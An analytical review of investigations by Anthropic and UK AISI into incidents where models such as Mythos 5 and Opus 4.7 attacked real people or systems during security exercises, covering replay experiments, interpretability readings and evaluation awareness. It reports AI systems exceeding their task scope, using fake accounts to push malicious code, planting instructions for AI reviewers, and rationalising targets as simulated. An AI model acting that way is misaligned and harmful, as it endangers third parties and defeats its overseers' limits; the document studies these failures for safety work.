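The certificate edit may also have changed the model's wording more than its belief. After the replays, Anthropic asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged this in 17% of cases with signs of reality, 10% with no edit and 3% with signs of simulation, though the error bars for the first two overlap. These figures combine both points in the run, so they aren't directly comparable with the 88%, but they suggest that many of the statements that the target "might" be real were hedges. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm wasn't enough to deter the model, but the edit may instead have produced little such awareness.

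A certificate leaves the model to draw its own conclusion, which is where it had been going wrong. The explicit statement supplied that conclusion and ruled out the model's usual excuse. The model might also have taken the statement as a warning that the host was off limits. An equally blunt line saying that the host was simulated but not part of the exercise could test this. The model should continue if its behavior depends only on whether the host is real, and stop if it had read the original line as a prohibition.

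The outcome measures also seem to differ. Anthropic reports actions outside the practice network for the certificate edit, but only uploads by the original route for the explicit statement. Some of the drop from 45% to zero may come from this narrower measure.

Whether the belief in a simulation explains the upload therefore depends on what the model would have believed instead. If it had been certain that PyPI was real, it would almost certainly not have published the package there. If it had only suspected that PyPI was real, it would probably have done much the same thing. The July explanation didn't distinguish these two cases, and it is right only about the first.

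### How quickly a reminder wore off

Anthropic tested momentum by inserting a message near the points where the model took harmful actions. The message stated that only systems named in the task were in scope and told the model not to interact with any others. What changed was the number of turns between the message and the action:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
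|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity overrode the instruction, and that the same effect biased the model's reading of the evidence. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. But the model may simply give more weight to whatever it read last. Putting three turns of harmless activity after the reminder would help separate these explanations.

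The experiment may also make momentum look stronger than it was in the run if Anthropic copied the intervening turns from that run. The model would have written those turns before any reminder existed, so the transcript would have shown it apparently ignoring an instruction, and it might have inferred that the instruction didn't apply.

Anthropic had suggested in July that the model probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. If so, unclear instructions were also a but-for cause. The reminder experiment casts some doubt on this, because the instruction lost more than half its effect in three turns and the run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. But the reminder came after the model had started on its plan. A limit in the original prompt might have prevented the plan. Testing this would require running the exercise from the beginning.

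Other models responded differently to the same history, so history can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic gave nine models the transcript up to action 67 and sampled one more turn. Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, the lowest rate. Most of the others declined 53–67% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always did. The other models may have been more likely to stop because the earlier actions weren't theirs. Even so, the comparison suggests that Mythos 5 had an unusually strong tendency to continue.

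### Hints of unstated doubt

Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model hadn't written down. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The difference is small, and uncertainty about another part of the task could have contributed to it.

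Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose, gave similar suggestive evidence. Of 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had descriptions indicating that something was real, although the surrounding text contained no such language. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the description mentioned a real one. The model may have registered that the page was real, or the description may have reflected the page's resemblance to an ordinary checkout.

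The autoencoders' descriptions also showed signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model reported that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. A typical description was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" of a gap between what the model wrote and what it believed. That seems right, since neither tool shows whether the supposed doubt affected what the model did. A stronger test would be to amplify the doubt, check whether the model stops, and compare the result with the effect of an equally large random change.

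### The research model that stopped

The unreleased research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, and in July its behaviour was Anthropic's main reason for optimism. Its practice target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it was a sealed replica, and broke into an outside organisation's system. At action 1238, it recognised a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic said it most wanted to see this behaviour, and only the newest of the three models had shown it, but it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

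When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Small changes had large effects:

| Change at the point where the model had stopped | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company name or other details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a statement that the situation is real | 100% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
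| Reasoning begins with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The July account described the run correctly but made the outcome look more typical than it was. The real company's name seems to have been one cause of the stop, since the model never stopped when the details looked fake, but stopping so soon was also lucky. Anthropic adds that the model might still have stopped later, despite the low rate over ten actions. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely.

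During the run, the model also interpreted evidence differently from a separate copy that saw each piece alone. While considering whether the internet was real, it treated 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system, compared with 66% for the copy. In 75% of replays of this period, it concluded that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets but always looked for simulated ones.

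A change to the instructions had a stronger effect than most changes to the evidence. Anthropic gave the model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised that it would not be penalised. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In replays that started when it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. So the lack of an acceptable way to stop was probably an important cause of the attack, and may have helped make the simulation theory attractive.

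Another incident suggests the same thing. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run and also broke into an outside party's machine. Anthropic discovered this only in August and has studied it less closely. It would also be useful to test Mythos 5 with a way to give up, particularly around the time it was struggling to open an account.

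When asked about its reasoning, the research model admitted bias at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked just after committing to the upload. These admissions call for some caution, because at least one version of the question described the bias before asking about it, and a model may agree with whatever description it is given.

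### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently, in an exercise involving a fictional company that happened to have nearly the same name as a real one. After failing to get into its practice target, the model found the real company's website, downloaded user records and modified some of them. In its reasoning, it described the site and its users as real.

In July, this made Opus 4.7 look like the worst of the three, since it was the only one that had kept attacking after recognising that a system was real. Its answers to Anthropic's later questions suggested that it thought it had permission. It said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. On average, it estimated a 47% probability that the company was real and had an arrangement with the organisers, and a 25% probability that the company had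 nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic then edited what the model saw when it discovered the website:

| Added evidence | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| Registration record showing an established business | about 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | about 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

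After the notice, nearly all the model's remaining activity was only reading pages or data. The false belief was therefore about permission, and correcting it changed the model's behaviour. That doesn't make it an honest mistake in the ordinary sense, because the model questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a real company's system, the model admitted every time that it had no permission.

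Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both carried on despite evidence that their targets were real, but for different reasons. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so the registration record added nothing new. Mythos 5 started to write that its target might be real and continued anyway. An investigator who looked only at their actions could easily have given both models the same diagnosis.

### Looking for a cause in training

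None of these replays can explain why Mythos 5 was prone to such reasoning. Anthropic looked for a structuring cause in its training and found no single one. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, the model had justified reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic suggests that training in so many artificial environments may have taught its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

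This habit became less common during Mythos 5's training. In one group of website and computer tasks, its rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% later. That doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that training rewarded the habit, though the model might still have acquired it earlier or from a broader tendency to excuse shortcuts.

Anthropic has better evidence about what could have reduced the biased reasoning. It took a version of the model from midway through training and gave it more exercises that reward respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response is to give up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 in simulated scenarios, compared with about 5.2 before the extra exercises and about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had removed early exercises of this kind from the final training,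 partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers their removal a mistake. The comparison supports the view that training contributed to biased reasoning, but it doesn't show that the extra exercises would have prevented this upload.

### How far to trust the September account

Anthropic lists several weaknesses in its methods. The wording of a question could change the answer. Replays sometimes used another Claude model to simulate tool responses. They also kept the earlier part of the transcript, so harmful actions already in it may have encouraged more. Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check every grade. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates.

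At action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time in the comparison between models, but it acted outside the practice network in only about 45% of the unedited replays in the certificate experiment. The experiments used different numbers of turns and apparently different standards for what counted as continuing, so neither figure can be taken as the probability that the model would have continued.

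Anthropic also writes that it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling or internal readings, because researchers have more experience with the former. This is surprising, given that a verdict based on written reasoning was withdrawn. The experiments that changed or isolated the evidence seem more informative for telling an honest mistake from a biased one, since they don't depend on the model correctly explaining why it acted.

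As the model's developer, Anthropic had an interest in the result. Its change of view is more credible because the July explanation placed most of the fault outside the model and the September one was less flattering. Its finding that its newer models behave better suits its interest more. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But whenever the newer models took such an action, they had written that the environment was fake, and this time they were right. The test therefore can't show how they would behave if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

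Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied on that report alone.

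Outside review also depends on what the investigators are allowed to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed a different question, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still state its main conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Experts with that access could repeat the certificate and reminder experiments and add the missing controls.

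## Two investigations of one attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. As in the package incident, the test was a capture-the-flag exercise and the model treated real people as part of it, but this time two organisations investigated.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block misuse because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities. They did 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, a model went beyond its task and took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

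XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched there for related projects. It chose one whose maintainer (the person who decides which changes to accept) was not involved in the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When reviewers objected, it called the problem an honest mistake and tried again. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

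The model called the people it was targeting "personas". It may have believed they were simulated, but that belief is harder to excuse here than in the package incident, where the prompt described a simulation without internet access. The system prompt that UK AISI published for this exercise contains no such description. Faulty instructions may have contributed, since in some runs they prohibited using a network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. But UK AISI found that the model also went beyond the task in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

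In August, AISI said its evidence about what the model had believed was mixed. It published a fuller analysis on October 23, the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two groups had shared and discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement on a point is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked independently.

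### Editing the summary

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, changed what the model knew by editing the summary that compaction leaves in place of a run's earlier history:

1. They produced a summary of the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that the model was on the live internet, or that an attack would affect real people. Others removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation.
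3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the results of its tool calls.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. With about 4 clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. With only 25 runs per level, the true stopping rate at any one level could be as high as about 11%, but that would barely narrow the gap between what the model said and what it did.

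"Continued the attack" is a broad category, though, covering both preparing a harmful action and attempting one. The researchers also replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones in every version, including the one with no clarifications. The replays therefore show that Mythos 5 could continue the attack without its own misleading label, but not whether the label had helped start it.

A more serious difficulty is that the edited summary contradicted itself. It described the maintainer as out of scope but kept the model's ranked list of next steps, which included submitting the malicious change. Mythos 5 may have followed the list simply because it was a plan, regardless of the facts above it. Removing the attack from the list without adding any clarifications would show how much the list contributed to the model's behavior.

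The researchers then added a closing section to the summary that contained all 16 clarifications. They repeated that the maintainers were real and out of scope, and told the model not to attack them and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three runs concerning, but the other 22 are just as useful for a diagnosis. The clarifications already stated that the maintainer was real and not an authorised target, so the new section mainly added a direct order, in capitals, at the end of the document. The model seems to have responded far more to the order than to the facts that justified it. Placing the same facts at the end without the order would test whether their position mattered too.

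In the package incident, by contrast, a plain statement that the host was real stopped the original upload. The model read it in a fresh tool result, where it may have been harder to overlook than in a long summary.

### Answering a question and doing a task

Järviniemi and colleagues propose two explanations for the gap. One is motivated reasoning, which was also Anthropic's conclusion about the package incident. The other is that the agent's safety training carried over well to answering direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks.

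As in the package incident, the question itself may also have made the model think of harm. In a separate set of exercises from the same investigation, Mythos 5 said it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it respects the limits it has been given) in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. A question could presumably prompt it to mention harm in the same way. The model's answers therefore show that it could work out that the attack was harmful, but not that it had done so while attacking.

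Across the models that continued the attack, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The rest contained no argument about harm that could have been biased, so they fit poor generalisation or inattention better than motivated reasoning. Bias is easier to see in other runs. Considering a comment in a public discussion, Mythos 5 wrote "it's public GitHub, careful — but this is presumably staged", while acknowledging that one of the users was real. The researchers chose that example for clarity from a small random sample, so it does not show how common the pattern is.

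The size of the gap also depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often said yes and attacked anyway. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The finding is therefore better supported for Mythos 5 than for models in general.

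### Evidence that fits both stories

When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, it most often cited a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. It inferred from this file that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the organisers. This argument appeared in 90% of answers. Järviniemi and colleagues call it invalid because a human who programs with an AI assistant would have the same file.

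The rule behind their objection is that evidence changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how probable it is under each:

new odds of "simulated" = old odds × Pr(file if simulated) / Pr(file if real)

If the file is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A ratio of 1 may be slightly too low here, because not every human maintainer uses an AI assistant. If every planted project would contain the file and one real project in five does, the ratio is 5, and a 1% chance that the maintainer is simulated rises to about 5%. The file would then be weak evidence of a simulation, far too weak to justify an attack.

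Several of the model's other arguments were worse. In 21% of answers, it noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. In 17%, it reasoned that a legitimate exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. That argument assumes that the organisers had intended the attack, and the model was using the best reason to stop as a reason to continue.

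### Motive, uneven training or habit

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain their use. The researchers infer that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it finish the task.

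The inference is reasonable, but it has to exclude a third explanation, the habit of assuming a simulation that Anthropic suspected its models had learned in training. Such a habit would also produce bad arguments in one direction only. The main findings bear on the three explanations as follows:

| Finding about Mythos 5 | Bias towards finishing the task | Safety training that carries over poorly to long tasks | Habit of assuming a simulation |
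|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the attack harmful when asked, but continues | fits if the bias operates mainly during the task | fits | fits poorly |
| Gives invalid arguments only for "simulated" | fits | no clear prediction | fits |
| Says "simulated" more often as the attack goes on | fits | fits if longer tasks weaken the training | no clear prediction |
| Always says "simulated" after investigating the question | fits if the unfinished exercise still has an influence | no clear prediction | fits |

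The third finding is the best evidence for a bias. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid arguments. A simple difference between answering questions and doing tasks can't explain this, because the model was answering a question each time.

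New evidence might have justified the change, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge whether the tool results linked the maintainer to the exercise. It found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a link in 1. The made-up tool results might also have looked increasingly artificial, which this check didn't test. Mythos 5 wrote about that possibility in only 9% of runs, so it probably wasn't the main reason for the change.

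The last finding is harder for the motivated-reasoning account to explain. The researchers told the models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 said "simulated" every time, while the other models said "real" in most runs. Because the task was now to find the truth, a false answer would not help Mythos 5 complete it. The result looks more like a habit, unless the model still treated the original exercise as unfinished. Järviniemi and colleagues add that the right inference is unclear, since the investigation took place in a simulated environment.

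In all these experiments, a habit of assuming simulations and a bias towards finishing the task would both favour the answer that the maintainer was simulated. Separating the two explanations would require a task that succeeds only if the maintainer is real, such as reporting a security flaw to the person responsible for the code. Given the same evidence, a model biased towards finishing its task should then argue that the maintainer is real, while one with a habit of assuming simulations should still say "simulated".

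The uneven-training explanation needs a different test. An investigator could require the model to state, before every action, whether the action would harm a real person. If the model then stopped, it probably hadn't considered the harm before. If it wrote "yes" and carried on, that would rule out inattention. If its answers drifted towards "no" without new evidence, that would favour motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues knew too little about how Anthropic trained the model to test the training explanation directly, and they describe their evidence for it as relatively indirect.

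### One hundred invented exercises

To test whether the attack was a one-off, the researchers built 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models on them, with 200 to 500 runs per model. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of long, unsuccessful attempts to break into it. They recorded how far each model went towards attacking an unrelated third party, up to trying to deliver malicious code.

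| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
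| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 0%, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly cited difficulties that a more capable model might overcome. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. It created a fake identity in 27% of its runs.

Six of the eight models attempted delivery at least once, so the behaviour isn't limited to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic. But the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers in ordinary use, or even in ordinary tests, because the invented exercises all start after legitimate methods have failed for hours, when a model should be most likely to try something else. In the original exercise, Mythos 5 took actions beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and most of those fell well short of the attack on the maintainer.

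### When the model notices the test

A model's awareness of a test can mislead investigators. A model that notices it is in a simulation may attack because it thinks nobody will be hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. But it may look safer than it is if it suspects that its own conduct is being tested.

GPT-6 Astra raised the first problem so often that the researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the replays. They kept Astra in the 100 exercises, where it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and every other model in under 10%. The tool results were in fact made up, so Astra's rate of 32% is hard to interpret. The researchers point out that its attacks still broke the rules of its task.

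Excluding Astra was sensible, but the decision relied on what the model wrote, so a model that noticed the simulation without mentioning it would have stayed in. Exclusion also can't change the fact that the maintainer was real in the original run but simulated in the replay, so when Mythos 5 said that it was dealing with a simulation, it was correct about the run it was in. Järviniemi and colleagues deal with this by judging the model's arguments rather than its conclusion. This works well for the CLAUDE.md argument, which is bad whether the maintainer is real or simulated, but it helps less in interpreting the attacks themselves.

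Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the results, and it was also one of the models tested in the experiments. Having a different model or a person classify a sample of its runs would show whether it classified its own behavior leniently.

The researchers also acknowledge as limitations that they studied only security exercises and relied heavily on reasoning and answers written by the models under investigation, though they say they couldn't have understood the incident without that material. This reliance weakens their explanation more than their central result, because they can tell whether the model continued the attack from its actions, but their evidence for "motivated reasoning" is mostly what it wrote.

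### Where Anthropic agreed and where it differed

Anthropic investigated more of the original runs than AISI's alignment team did. It studied the main transcript closely and also examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had acted beyond its task. XenoSpectrum reports that the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of those eight runs, and in five tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code. AISI's team concentrated on the attack on the maintainer and then moved to invented exercises. Anthropic's material is better for showing what else Mythos 5 did in the real test, while AISI's is better for comparing the model with others.

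Both groups found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared, and that newer models attacked much less. Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the package incident. According to XenoSpectrum's account of the two investigations, models were less likely to attack if they recognised the harm early, but they almost never stopped an attack once they had begun it. This fits the momentum that Anthropic found in the package incident. It also suggests a weakness in AISI's main replay, which starts when the attack is already under way. Clarifications might have had a much larger effect if they had been added before the model chose the maintainer as a target.

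The two accounts focus on different aspects of Mythos 5's state of mind. Järviniemi and colleagues concentrate on how it reached a false conclusion about the maintainer. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". If the model had sincerely and reasonably thought that the maintainer was a character in a game, deceiving him would have been closer to bluffing at cards. The charge of dishonesty is therefore strongest if the belief was biased or insincere, which AISI's evidence about invalid arguments supports. Anthropic had also reported, in the safety document for Mythos 5, that internal readings in other tests showed the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. Because that finding came from different tests, it makes insincerity more plausible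 here without establishing it.

The clearest disagreement is over why newer models attacked less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it can't separate that effect from the newer Claude models' greater tendency to recognise when their alignment is being tested. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected a test.

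Figures from Anthropic's own audits don't resolve the matter. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the share of audit transcripts in which internal readings linked awareness of a test to something the model did. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. Across the first three, attacks in AISI's exercises fell from 1% to 0.3% to 0% as awareness rose. The differences are tiny, and either better training or greater awareness could produce that pattern if both increased from one model to the next. cheema objects that Anthropic measures how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour.

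After the package incident, Anthropic tried extra exercises in respecting limits. The results suggest that training can help, but a model might also learn from these exercises to recognise the kind of scenario where restraint earns a reward.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by intervening inside the network. They would find the activations that represent awareness of a test, weaken them in a newer model, and rerun the same exercises, with random changes of equal size as a control. If attacks became common when they weakened the awareness but not when they made the random changes, awareness had been preventing the attacks. If the model still refused to attack, and further readings confirmed that it no longer represented the exercises as tests, better training would be the more likely explanation.
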